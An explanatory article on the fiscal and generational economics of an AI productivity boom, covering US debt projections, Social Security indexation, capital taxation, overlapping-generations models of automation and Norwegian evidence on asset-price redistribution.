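A Social Security pension rises with wages until retirement and only with prices afterwards, so a retiree's share of the gains from growth depends on when they retire. Suppose everyone retires at 65, wages rise as much as GDP does in the first scenario (5% above the baseline after one decade, 10% after two and 16% after three), and the pension reflects the whole wage gain at retirement.

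| Age in 2026 | Year of retirement | AI's addition to the pension, for life | Pension relative to wages in 2056, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2026 | 0% | −14% |
| 55 | 2036 | 5% | −9% |
| 45 | 2046 | 10% | −5% |
| 35 | 2056 | 16% | 0% |

The actual formula uses wages from a few years before retirement, so the real additions would be a little smaller. Everyone in the table could buy at least as much with their pension as they could without AI. But for today's 65-year-olds who live to 95, workers' pay would move 16% further ahead of their pensions than it would without AI. Higher share prices would compensate only retirees who own shares.

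In a generational account, the 65-year-old's benefits are the same with AI as without it. Under the standard closing rule, the money that price indexation saves lowers taxes on the unborn. If Congress decided to raise pensions already in payment along with wages, the saving would go to retirees instead. Suppose this cost 5 in the small budget, so that living cohorts paid 70 after all. Future cohorts would then pay 24% of their incomes if government purchases stayed fixed and 34% if they grew.

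The rest of the spending slippage is not as clearly ordered by age. Medicare spending per patient grows with GDP per person in the long run, but CBO's scenario method holds it unchanged for the first ten years. This is a simplification, not a legal limit on what older patients receive. Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program cover fewer people when growth lifts families above the income limits. Some of those families will be better off with higher pay, and others will miss the insurance.

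Discretionary spending covers defence, roads, research, education and veterans' health care. CBO's scenarios assume that faster growth adds nothing to this spending. Dynan and colleagues instead let it follow inflation for ten years and GDP after that, as CBO does in its main projection. It still falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056 in the first scenario, and it would fall to 4.0% under CBO's assumption. Students, patients and commuters would notice the decline, but a generational account would show only the lower taxes because the method leaves out the value of government purchases.

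This baseline may not deserve the name "current policy". US discretionary spending outside defence and total revenue have shown no trend relative to GDP for about six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. Legislatures have tended to spend more as the country grew richer, so Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, conclude that much of the improvement relies on spending patterns "not consistent with policymakers' past behaviour". The evidence is strongest for the programmes that Congress votes on each year and weaker for Social Security, where price indexation is set in law and changing it would require new legislation.

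### Interest rates and taxes on capital

CBO assumes that interest rates rise or fall by about as much as TFP growth does, which offsets part of the effect of faster or slower growth on debt. American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a CBO scenario in which TFP grows half a percentage point more slowly, interest rates are half a percentage point lower and debt reaches 211% of GDP in 2054.

If interest rates did not rise at all in the first AI scenario, the improvement in debt after thirty years would be about 51 points instead of 39. Foreign investors might supply enough money to hold rates down, or heavy spending on data centres and power stations might push them up by more than CBO assumes. The timing is uncertain too. The IMF note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) points out that if investors expect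 rapid growth, real interest rates can rise before the growth arrives. A government with large debts would then pay more interest first and collect the extra tax later, at the expense of people whose peak taxpaying years fall in between. The note adds that markets show little sign of expecting such growth soon. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that faster productivity growth could even deepen the deficit, partly through higher rates.

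The fourth scenario shows how strongly the result depends on taxes. AI adds twice as much to yearly TFP growth as in the second scenario, yet debt falls by the same 49 points, because all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the government taxes it lightly. Dynan and colleagues build their tax rate in steps. New investments that only just cover their cost of funding face a rate of about 10%. Existing assets and unusually high profits face the 21% corporate tax and then an effective tax of 9% on capital gains, which together come to

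1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28%

They assume that AI income splits evenly between the two kinds, which gives a tax rate of 19%, and lower this to 15% to allow for tax evasion. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains, the average tax rate would be 25.9%, and debt in 2056 would be 94 percentage points lower, at about 81% of GDP, which is below today's level.

The gap between 15% and 25.9% therefore accounts for 45 points of debt, or roughly 4 points of debt for each point of tax. At that rate, leaving out only the allowance for evasion would raise the improvement from 49 to about 65 points. Most readers would overlook this assumption, but it changes the result by more than the difference between the first two scenarios.

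The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, finds that the extra revenue from rapid AI growth could be about half as large by 2030 if more of the income goes to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget*, estimates that support for people who lose their jobs could also absorb 15% to 40% of the new revenue.

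### How much growth to assume

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) gives the best-known low estimate, that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over, less than 5%, by the average cost saving per task. CBO's figure, added to its baseline in February 2026, is similar at 0.1 points a year.

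Later estimates are many times larger. The first two below come from Yale's modelling and from research that the Washington Examiner article relies on.

- Yale's researchers took 2.5% yearly growth in labour productivity, the median that a survey of economists expected for 2025 to 2030, according to Fortune (2026). With that growth and no mass unemployment, federal debt levels off as a share of the economy, as Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports.
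- Productivity growth would rise by 0.9 points, from about 1.8% to 2.7% a year.
- The OBR puts the possible British gain at up to 0.8 points, mostly in the second half of the coming decade, according to *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*. The baseline in its long-term report has productivity growing 1.4% a year.

The low estimates rest on an outdated assumption that few tasks would be worth automating. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with 2023 chatbots, and today's models can do far more of the work and cost much less to run. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some frontier models has dropped by more than 99%, so a task that was once too expensive to automate may now be cheap. An analyst who still uses 0.07 points a year should explain what would keep such cheap and capable systems out of most workplaces.

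Energy supply, regulation and work that must be done in person can all slow the spread of AI, and the official statistics do not yet show an AI boom. US labour productivity grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year from 2022. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI did not cause the rise. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of Luck's paper, explains that firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later grew without hiring many more. None of six measures of AI use had a statistically significant link with productivity across industries. Adjusted for how intensively firms used workers and machines, total factor productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to March 2026. These findings are good evidence against crediting AI with the growth of the past four years, but much weaker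 evidence about the 2030s, since firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

Each tenth of a percentage point of labour productivity growth changes the US deficit by about $300 billion over ten years, according to the same summary. At that rate, the ten-year deficit would differ by about $2.4 trillion between a gain of 0.1 points and one of 0.9 points.

The growth rate without AI is also uncertain. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who finds that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as major new technologies arrived. Electricity and computers may have sustained that rate rather than raised it, and AI might do the same. Suppose TFP grows 1.6% a year with AI. If it would have grown 1.1% without AI, the gain from AI is 0.5 percentage points. If older sources of growth are running out and it would have grown only 0.8%, the gain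 is 0.8 points, even though the economy looks the same in both cases.

### Official and other scenarios

CBO has tested the effects of faster growth for years, though not as an AI forecast. In its 2023 projections, an extra half point of TFP growth lowered debt in 2053 from 181% to 137% of GDP, and half a point less raised it to 228%. The 44-point reduction is slightly larger than the 39 points that Dynan and colleagues find. Their more generous treatment of discretionary spending tends to make their estimate smaller, but the two calculations also start from different baselines.

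The IMF note uses "baseline" in another sense. It comes from a December 2025 workshop where about 50 economists and AI experts discussed two scenarios. Both assume that AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. AI spreads slowly and unevenly in the "baseline" scenario and fast in the "runaway" scenario. Both scenarios include AI, so the difference between them measures the effect of how fast it spreads. In both, taxes on wages bring in less while the need for social spending grows. The participants did not quantify debt, and Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that no single "baseline" AI future exists for policymakers to assume.

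*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) uses a ten-year model that starts with a once-in-a-generation productivity boom, which would cut the yearly federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. It then adds longer lives, a shift of income from wages to capital, people leaving the labour force, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI. Together these could reverse more than half of that improvement, leaving the deficit above 4%. The assumed growth rate still matters more than any other variable.

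If AI lengthens lives, it can raise spending on older people instead of lowering it. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) examines how AI could change spending on older Americans through death rates, the price of health care and the demand for it. By 2044 the yearly deficit could be 1.63% of GDP higher or 0.82% lower, depending on how AI changes medicine. Pensions and Medicare cost more if AI mainly keeps people alive longer, and less if it mainly makes treatment cheaper. A cohort that lives longer has gained something, but its generational account records only the larger benefits and the bill they leave to others.

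### Two baselines instead of one

Any rule for projecting policy favours some groups over others. If spending on services rises only with prices, the projection assumes that voters in a boom will accept a government that shrinks relative to the economy and retirees who fall behind workers. Holding spending constant as a share of GDP assumes that every future legislature will spend its part of the gains, which nearly guarantees that growth won't fix the budget. A critic could fairly object that showing both projections means making two arbitrary choices instead of one.

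Showing both baselines lets readers use the difference to see how much of a result comes from AI and how much from the policy rule. Removing the spending and revenue contributions from Dynan and colleagues' first scenario gives a rough second baseline for their estimate.

| Rule after AI raises growth | Fall in debt by 2056, points of GDP | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law and CBO's methods | 39 | 136% |
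| Spending keeps pace with GDP | 9 | 166% |
| Spending and revenue both keep pace | 7 | 168% |

These figures come from subtraction, not new simulations, and a full model would give somewhat different numbers because the channels affect one another. The choice of rule still clearly matters more here than the 12 points that depend on interest rates. Under the first rule, later taxpayers inherit a much smaller debt, but people who have already retired don't share in the growth. Under the last rule, retirees and people who rely on public services share in the growth, and later taxpayers inherit nearly the same debt as they would without AI.

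Debt could fall outside the range of the two baselines. Congress passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, and if it did so again in a boom, debt could end up higher than either baseline suggests. An analyst can cover such cases by also reporting the break-even value, as with θ in the small budget, so that readers can compare it with their own view of how far spending will follow incomes. Past behaviour suggests that θ is close to 1 for the services Congress funds each year, which is above the break-even value of 0.8 in that example.

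Whatever rule an analyst picks has to apply to both the path with AI and the path without it. Otherwise, part of the measured effect of AI will come from the change of rule. If a British analyst assumed that welfare payments rise with earnings in the baseline but with prices in the AI scenario, AI would appear to save about 3% of GDP a year by the 2070s, even if it had no effect on the economy.

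## Wages against returns to capital: which birth cohorts gain

An AI boom usually affects a birth cohort more through pay and the return on savings than through government budgets. When machines take over work that young people do, wages can fall while the owners of machines earn more. In that case, a 65-year-old with savings and no job gains, while a 25-year-old loses pay now but later gets a higher return on whatever they still manage to save.

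Falling wages can also hurt people who are not yet born, because workers save less and the next cohort starts with fewer machines, buildings and skills. Economists call automation immiserizing when it raises productivity but leaves later cohorts worse off or lowers long-run output.

### One cohort gains and the rest lose

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) gives the starkest example. Everyone in its model economy lives for two periods. Young people do unskilled work, spend half their wage and invest the other half in machines and their own skills. When old, they spend all the income from both. Machines do the same work as unskilled young people, and skilled older people turn the result into finished goods. In period 3, the machines unexpectedly and permanently become ten times as efficient.

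| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine efficiency | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime welfare of those young in the period | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

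People who are young in period 2 earn the old wage, and when they grow old, their machines become ten times as efficient. Young people in period 3 compete with those machines and earn half the old wage. They save half as much as their parents did, so period 4 begins with 1.27 units of machines and skills instead of 2.55.

Each cohort's welfare score is the square root of the product of its consumption when young and its consumption when old, so a percentage gap between scores is equivalent to the same percentage change in consumption in both periods of life. The period-2 cohort is 95% better off than the one before it. The next cohort is 1% worse off, and every later cohort is 20% worse off.

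Output nevertheless stays permanently 25% above its old level, but the timing of consumption gets worse. In the new long run, each person consumes about 1.0 when young and 20.6 when old, compared with 2.6 and 13.0 before. People would prefer to consume more when young and less when old, but only the old have goods to lend, and they will die before the loan can be repaid.

In this example, the wage falls because machines replace workers, and lower saving matters less than is usually suggested. Sachs and Kotlikoff also run a version in which people foresee the jump in efficiency. Young people in period 2 then save as much as before, 2.55, but put more of it into machines and less into skills, and the wage still drops straight to 2.03. Lower saving explains why output falls back from 51.88 to 22.66. If machines still needed unskilled workers to run them, a smaller stock of machines would lower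 wages as well.

Sachs and Kotlikoff point to US incomes by age as evidence that something like this was already happening. Men aged 45–54 had a median income 4% above that of men aged 25–34 in 1950, and 41% above it in 2011. For women, the gap went from −8% in 1950 to 15% in 1970 and 11% in 2011. These figures compare age groups in a given year rather than follow cohorts over time. Competition from low-wage countries, which Sachs and Kotlikoff also mention, could have widened the men's gap even if machines had no effect.

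### When later cohorts lose

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, reduce the question to one inequality. Firms can make the same good in two ways, with workers and ordinary machines or with robots alone. One unit of savings invested in robots yields A units of output. Savers put their money wherever it earns most, so ordinary machines must also yield A. Let e be capital's share of income in ordinary production and M the stock of ordinary machines, with the number of workers set to 1. Then

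return on ordinary machines: e × M^(e−1) = A, so M = (e/A)^(1/(1−e))

wage: w = (1−e) × M^e = (1−e) × (e/A)^(e/(1−e))

Better robots draw savings away from ordinary machines, so each worker has less equipment and the wage falls. A 1% rise in robot productivity, A, lowers the wage by about e/(1−e) per cent.

Now let f be the weight people give to consumption when young, and 1−f the weight on consumption when old. With the logarithmic preferences that Sachs and colleagues assume, people spend a share f of their wage and save the rest. Their lifetime welfare is

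ln w + (1−f) × ln A′ + a constant

where A′ is the productivity of robots when they are old. If robots improve by 1% for good, a later cohort loses e/(1−e) through its wage and gains 1−f through the return on its savings. It ends up worse off if

e/(1−e) > 1−f

The cohort that is young just before the improvement earned its wage under the old technology, so it avoids the effect on wages and always gains.

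With e at one third, the left side is 0.5. If f is 0.4, the right side is 0.6 and later cohorts gain. If f is 0.6, the right side is 0.4 and they lose. Suppose A rises from 1.25 to 2, which cuts the wage by 21%. The effects on lifetime welfare, as consumption equivalents, are:

| Cohort | f = 0.4 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young just before robots improve | +33% | +26% | +21% |
| All later cohorts | +5% | 0% | −5% |

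When e is one third, the break-even value of f is 0.5, so anyone even slightly impatient loses. An f of 0.6 corresponds to discounting one's own future by only 1.4% a year over thirty years. The result is sensitive to e: with f at 0.6, later cohorts break even when e is about 0.29 and gain below that.

The same test applies to Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, with the income share of skills in place of e. That share is 40% in their published results, although their text sets it at 50%, which does not match the table. At 40%, the left side is 0.67, and later cohorts would gain only if f were below one third, but Sachs and Kotlikoff set it at one half.

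### Taxing the old to pay the young

In principle, everyone can gain from a rise in productivity. Sachs and colleagues propose taxing retirees' capital income to give the young a grant equal to the fall in the wage.

In the losing case, where e is one third and f is 0.6, the wage falls from 0.344 to 0.272, and a grant of 0.072 makes up the difference. The young therefore have the same income as before and still save 0.138. When A is 2, retirees get back their savings plus a return of 0.138, and a 52% tax on that return covers the grant. After tax, each unit saved returns 1.48, compared with 1.25 before robots improved. Every cohort ends up 7% better off, including the one that would have gained 21% without the tax.

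This works because the same stock of capital now produces more, so total income rises. If the young get exactly what they had before, the old must have more than before, even after paying the tax.

This transfer works like Social Security in reverse. The first retirees pay for a grant they never received when young, while each later cohort receives the grant first and pays the tax afterwards. A generational account on its own would show the first retirees paying more and receiving nothing in return, even though they gain overall.

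Sachs and Kotlikoff instead have the government seize about a fifth of the old generation's machines in period 3. It keeps reinvesting that amount and pays the rest of the income from its machines to each new generation of young people. The period-2 cohort's score drops from 11.22 to 10.48, still far above the 5.76 it would have had without better machines. Later cohorts reach about 16.4, nearly three times the original level.

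Gains on that scale depend on the government earning a riskless return of roughly twenty times its investment every generation, which over thirty years is more than 10% a year. The levy also has to come as a surprise. If savers in period 2 expected it, they would invest less in machines and more in skills, which the government does not seize. The results for the tax on capital income depend on logarithmic preferences, under which people save the same share of their income whatever the return. If people saved less when the after-tax return fell, the tax would raise less and leave the next cohort with less capital.

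### Work that robots cannot do

In the simple model, robots can make everything. Sachs and colleagues then add a second good that only people and ordinary machines can produce. Think of haircuts. Let b be the share of spending that goes to goods robots can make, and let a be capital's share of income in haircuts. While people and robots both still make the first kind of good, later cohorts lose if

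[b × e + (1−b) × a] / (1−e) > 1−f

If b is 1, this is the earlier condition. If people instead spend half their money on haircuts and a is 0.2, the left side drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and a cohort with f at 0.6 breaks even instead of losing. If cutting hair takes no machines, the left side is 0.25, and only cohorts with f above 0.75 lose. Lower wages also make haircuts and other things that workers buy from one another cheaper.

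Sachs and colleagues simulate a rise in A from 1.25 to 2 and find that a tax of about 70% on retirees' capital income is still enough to hold young people's income constant and leave every generation better off.

Much better robots change the picture. Once they are productive enough, nobody makes the first kind of good by hand and everyone cuts hair. Robots turn out more and more goods, people still want to spend half their money on haircuts, and the number of barbers is fixed. The price of a haircut rises, and barbers' wages can rise with it. Higher wages mean more saving, which pays for more robots. If K is this period's capital, next period's is

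K × A × (1−b)(1−f)(1−a) / [1 − (1−a)(1−b)f]

With b at 0.5, f at 0.6 and a at 0.2, capital grows without limit if A is above 4.75 and shrinks if A is below 4.75. A 4.75-fold return over thirty years is about 5.3% a year.

Welfare therefore follows what Sachs and colleagues call a "noisy U" as robots improve. In one simulation, robots get better every five periods. The first two improvements raise one cohort's welfare and lower that of the cohorts that follow. The third starts a cycle. In some periods only robots make goods, so wages are low and young people save little. That leaves too little capital to keep production fully automated, so factories hire people again and wages recover. People who work when wages are high and retire in a robot-only period do well, while those born one period later do badly. The fourth improvement starts growth that never ends, and all later cohorts gain.

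On this account, the danger comes from machines that are good enough to compete with workers but too weak to start sustained growth. The bottom of the U could still last for several generations, so the recovery could come too late for many people born during it. The result also depends on people spending a fixed share of their money on each kind of good. Sachs and colleagues note that the losses would be larger if demand shifted towards what robots make.

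### Large simulations

Two-period models show what can happen, but not how likely it is. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, 2015) relies on the same saving channel, in which automation moves income from young savers to old spenders and can lower output in the long run. Three of its four authors later tested the idea in a far more detailed model. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions and follows 101 age groups at three skill levels, with actual tax and pension systems. It found the saving effect "relatively unimportant". Wages fell in the simulations, but not by enough to shift much income from savers to spenders, and the capital stock ended up larger with automation than without it.

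Gains and losses differ sharply by skill. The baseline projects forward the shift in US income shares since 1980. Between 2017 and 2050, the US high-skilled wage rises by 28.8% and the low-skilled wage falls by 22.8%. In 2050, 92.5% of the world's high-skilled workers are better off than they would be without automation, while 85.7% of low-skilled workers and 71.5% of all workers are worse off. The average worker loses 0.9% in lifetime welfare.

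In this model, a basic income costing 3.9% to 5.1% of GDP a year would leave no American generation worse off. The government borrows to pay for it for twenty years, then raises average income tax rates by 5 to 14 percentage points. Low-skilled Americans break even, and high-skilled Americans give up about half their gain. Taxes on capital income, which work well in the two-period model, were either less efficient in this one or could not protect everyone.

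In the IMF study *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) use an overlapping-generations model of economies open to world capital markets. They find that AI shifts income towards capital, which favours older households with assets over younger ones who live on their pay. Among workers, the high-skilled gain most.

The details here come from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). People in the model start work at 21 and can live to 100. Capital's share of income rises at two, five or ten times its historical US pace, and the tenfold case is meant as an extreme. AI adds roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points to yearly growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones. Across countries and speeds, 65-year-olds gain sooner and by more than people of 25 or 45. The younger groups gain mainly through higher wages, and the 65-year-olds mainly through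 income from capital. Faster AI widens the gap because firms compete harder for capital and push up its return. In some scenarios, wages of low- and middle-skilled workers fall for a time.

These figures measure total income at ages 25, 45 and 65, counting wages, capital income and pensions. They don't measure lifetime welfare, and a cohort can gain on one measure and lose on the other. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, from period 5 on, the old consume nearly 60% more than the old did before the change, and the young earn 60% less. Every retiree from period 4 on belongs to a cohort that lost over its whole life, though a chart by age would show retirees permanently better off. The reverse is also possible, since a 25-year-old in Seoul whose income rises less than a retiree's this year may own plenty of high-return capital by 2065.

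*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) presents the newest world model. It updates the 2021 model and adds two faster scenarios for AI. In "Accelerating AI", the US capital share rises about four times as fast as on past trends, and in "Transformative AI" ten times as fast. The table shows the United States in 2050 under the UN's 2024 population forecast. The two income rows are GDP multiplied by the income shares.

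| | Past trend continues | Accelerating AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| GDP, trillions of 2017 dollars | 46.0 | 54.2 | 87.5 |
| Total pay, trillions | 29.2 | 30.2 | 35.4 |
| Total capital income, trillions | 16.8 | 24.0 | 52.2 |
| Payroll tax rate | 22.2% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| Household taxes as a share of income | 40.4% | 35.8% | 24.0% |

Under Transformative AI, American workers as a group earn 21% more than they would if past trends continued, even though their share of income drops from 63% to 40%. Capital income triples. The world return on capital in 2050 is 7.4% instead of 2.8%, which helps people who already have savings and young people who are building them. In an earlier simulation, from *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), the capital share reached 60% a decade later than it does here, and US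 GDP in 2050 was 71% above the baseline instead of 90%.

Workers elsewhere can lose, depending on when their country adopts the technology. For China, which adopts it in 2042, the same multiplication gives total pay 44% lower in 2050 than if past trends had continued, and 6% lower in 2100. Of the results from these large models, this is the closest to the long-lasting losses in the simple ones.

The tax rows show household taxes falling as a share of income and the payroll tax rate rising. Household taxes fall partly because the measure leaves out corporate tax, which brings in more as profits grow. The payroll tax rises because Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye keep the average pension in line with national income per person while wages shrink as a share of that income. By 2100 the US payroll tax rate is 37.5% under Transformative AI, against 28.2% on past trends. Retirees gain from both their savings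 and their pensions under this pension rule. Under actual US law, a pension already in payment follows prices, so young workers would bear a smaller burden and retirees would gain less.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye publish no lifetime welfare by birth cohort, and they give wages by skill only for the past-trend scenario. Even those wages need careful interpretation, because the US low-skilled wage rises by about 16% between 2017 and 2050 in this version but falls by 22.8% in the 2021 version. Part of the gap may come from a difference in units. The model assumes that each cohort's working capacity is 1% greater than the last one's, which adds 39% to pay per worker over 33 years but doesn't change pay per unit of capacity.

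| Model | What it reports | Does it show which cohorts gain over a lifetime? |
|---|---|---|
| Sachs and Kotlikoff; Sachs and colleagues | Lifetime welfare of each generation | Yes, for two-period lives |
| Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021 | Lifetime welfare by skill and region | Yes |
| Che and colleagues | Total income at 25, 45 and 65 | No |
| Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026 | Output, returns, tax rates, some wages | No |

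### Objections to the pessimistic result

Sachs and Kotlikoff's numbers assume that a machine can replace an unskilled worker perfectly. Their own general formula allows for less. Economists measure how easily firms swap one input for another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. Unskilled wages fall when machines improve only if

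elasticity between machines and unskilled workers > elasticity between their joint product and skilled workers / skilled workers' share of income

If skilled workers get 40% of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them and the combined input of machines and unskilled workers is 1, better machines lower unskilled wages only when the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers exceeds 2.5. At 2, better machines raise unskilled wages. Software that drafts half of an insurance report and leaves the rest to a clerk may well be below that threshold, while an agent that settles the whole claim is probably above it. Whether AI crosses the threshold therefore depends largely on how much of a job it can finish alone, which has been changing quickly.

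The simple models also assume that the winners spend everything, with all saving coming out of young people's wages and retirees leaving nothing behind. If wealthy retirees kept investing or left money to their children, capital would not run down in the same way. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues contrast their approach with models in which saving is a fixed share of income or one long-lived household does all of it. In those models automation nearly always turns out well, because investment holds up whoever receives the income. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who saves. Under Transformative AI the US saving rate does dip for a while, because people expect to be richer and start spending early, but in the long run their higher incomes more than rebuild the stock of capital.

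Foreign capital protects American wages only where machines still need people. If Americans save too little, savers in other countries can pay for the machines. On past trends, by 2050 the United States will use $220 trillion of capital and its residents will own $100 trillion of assets. Foreign savers would then keep American workers well equipped and collect the return on what they own. But in the one-good model of Sachs and colleagues, extra capital does not affect wages. The wage w depends on e and A but not on total savings, so any additional money goes into robots.

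Another objection is that people will find new work. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which scientists choose between automating old tasks and inventing new ones for people. When wages fall and capital becomes expensive, inventing work for people becomes more profitable, which slows automation. Under some assumptions, wages still take a very long time to recover. Recovery also depends on new tasks that AI cannot soon learn to do as cheaply as people.

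In the central case of *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* by Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna (2018), real wages fall at first and eventually rise above where they started, but this can take generations. A temporary fall like this hurts people already at work, whereas a permanent one would hurt everyone still to come.

Suppose AI lowers wages to 10% below the baseline this year, and wages then gain half a percentage point a year relative to the baseline, so they reach it after twenty years and are above it from then on. Everyone works from 25 to 64, and the discount rate is 3%.

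| Age now | Change in present value of remaining lifetime pay |
|---|---|
| 55 | −7.9% |
| 45 | −5.7% |
| 35 | −3.8% |
| 25 | −2.2% |
| 15 | +2.8% |
| 5 | +7.8% |

The oldest workers lose the largest share of their remaining pay, but they are the most likely to own assets that AI makes more valuable. If pay would otherwise have been $60,000 a year, the 55-year-old loses about $41,000 in present value, which a 14% rise in $300,000 of shares would offset. The 25-year-old loses about $31,000 and probably owns few or no shares.

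## Rising asset prices and inheritance

A 14% rise in the value of $300,000 of shares makes up for the 55-year-old's lost pay only if it lets them consume more over the rest of their life, and it may not. A share is a claim on future payments. Its price can rise because the payments will be larger, or because buyers will pay more for the same payments. Wealth statistics show the same gain in both cases, but the effects on young and old are very different.

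### A share that rises from $100 to $150

Suppose a share pays a dividend of $4 a year, and its price rises permanently from $100 to $150 while the dividend stays the same. A retiree who sells ten shares a year to live on receives $1,500 instead of $1,000, a gain of $500. A worker who buys ten shares a year for a pension loses $500 a year, because the same future dividends now cost more. Someone who holds 100 shares and never trades is $5,000 richer on paper but gains nothing, because they still receive $400 a year.

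If the dividend rises in proportion to the price, to $6, the retiree still gains $500 a year from sales and also receives $2 more a year on each unsold share. The person who never trades receives $600 a year instead of $400. The worker breaks even, because $1,000 of savings buys only 6.7 shares but those shares pay $40 a year, as ten shares did before.

An AI boom may well fall between these cases. Let s be the part of the price rise that higher dividends justify. At a discount rate of 4%, the share's original yield, the present value of a person's gain is

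gain = $50 × [s × shares owned now + (1 − s) × (shares sold later − shares bought later)]

with later trades discounted. The table applies this to three people who follow the same plan at different ages. Each buys ten shares a year from 25 to 64, then sells twenty a year for twenty years.

| Age now | Shares owned now | Dividends justify none of the rise | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | −$7,100 | −$3,500 | $0 |
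| 45 | 200 | −$600 | +$4,700 | +$10,000 |
| 65 | 400 | +$13,600 | +$16,800 | +$20,000 |

The 45-year-old breaks even if dividends justify about 6% of the rise. The 25-year-old breaks even only if dividends justify the whole rise, and can't gain because they own no shares when the price jumps. If dividends never rose and the price fell back to $100 just as the 25-year-old retired, their loss would grow to about $9,900.

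### The general rule, and what happened in Norway

Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-price redistribution*, turn the first case into a general rule. A person's welfare gain from higher valuations is

Σ R^(−t) × net sales in year t × price deviation in year t

where R is 1 plus the discount rate. The price deviation is the part of the current price that exceeds what the old ratio of price to dividends would imply. In the example, that ratio rises from 25 to 37.5, so a third of the new price is deviation, and a third of $1,500 is the retiree's $500.

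A higher share price raises the return shareholders have already earned and lowers the return still to come. If a share that pays a $4 dividend rises from $100 to $150, its dividend yield falls from 4% to 2.7%. The two effects cancel for people who never trade, so they don't gain. Among people who trade only with one another, gains and losses sum to zero because every sale is someone else's purchase.

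Fagereng and colleagues find that paper gains from rising asset prices become real ones when people sell, so they consider two simpler positions common among economists incomplete. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman treat rising asset prices as a real shift of resources to the wealthy. John Cochrane and Paul Krugman have argued that a higher price for the same income is a paper gain.

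The rule needs some care with AI firms, many of which invest heavily and pay small dividends. The relevant measure is the firm's cash flow after investment, whether the firm pays that out as dividends or uses it to buy back shares. Higher prices also help some owners who never sell, by letting them borrow more cheaply against what they own. In Norway that effect was small on average.

Fagereng and colleagues applied the rule to every Norwegian who was an adult at some point between 1994 and 2019. They used tax and property records, and traced ownership through up to ten layers of companies. In their baseline, house and share prices grow only as fast as rents and dividends. In reality, house prices rose much faster than rents, while mortgage rates fell.

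The higher valuations raised people's wealth on paper by an average of 16.4%, counting future earnings, but the average welfare gain was 0.0%. The people with the largest paper gains were often not the ones who benefited, and the rank correlation between paper gains and welfare gains was only 0.19.

| Age at end of 1993 | Average welfare gain | With four refinements |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | −$12,600 | −$4,300 |
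| 20–40 | +$25,400 | +$42,800 |
| 40–60 | +$25,300 | +$39,300 |
| 60–80 | +$10,600 | +$10,900 |

The figures are in 2011 dollars. The refinements allow for uncertain incomes, borrowing limits, large price changes, and prices that stay high for some time after 2019. They shrink the youngest group's loss without reversing it. Prices that stay high also shift part of the loss to people born after 1994, who will have to buy at those prices.

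Houses account for most of the redistribution, because young people buy them and older people sell them. Cheaper mortgages offset only part of the buyers' loss, because the yield on housing (rent as a share of price) fell by 5.7 percentage points on average, while mortgage rates fell by 2.5 points. People who were about 20 in 1993 gained the most from cheaper mortgages.

Gains and losses varied more within cohorts than between them. About 1% of Norwegians lost more than $185,000, and another 1% gained more than $273,000. The richest 1% of each cohort had paper gains equal to 44.5% of their initial wealth and welfare gains equal to 3.1%.

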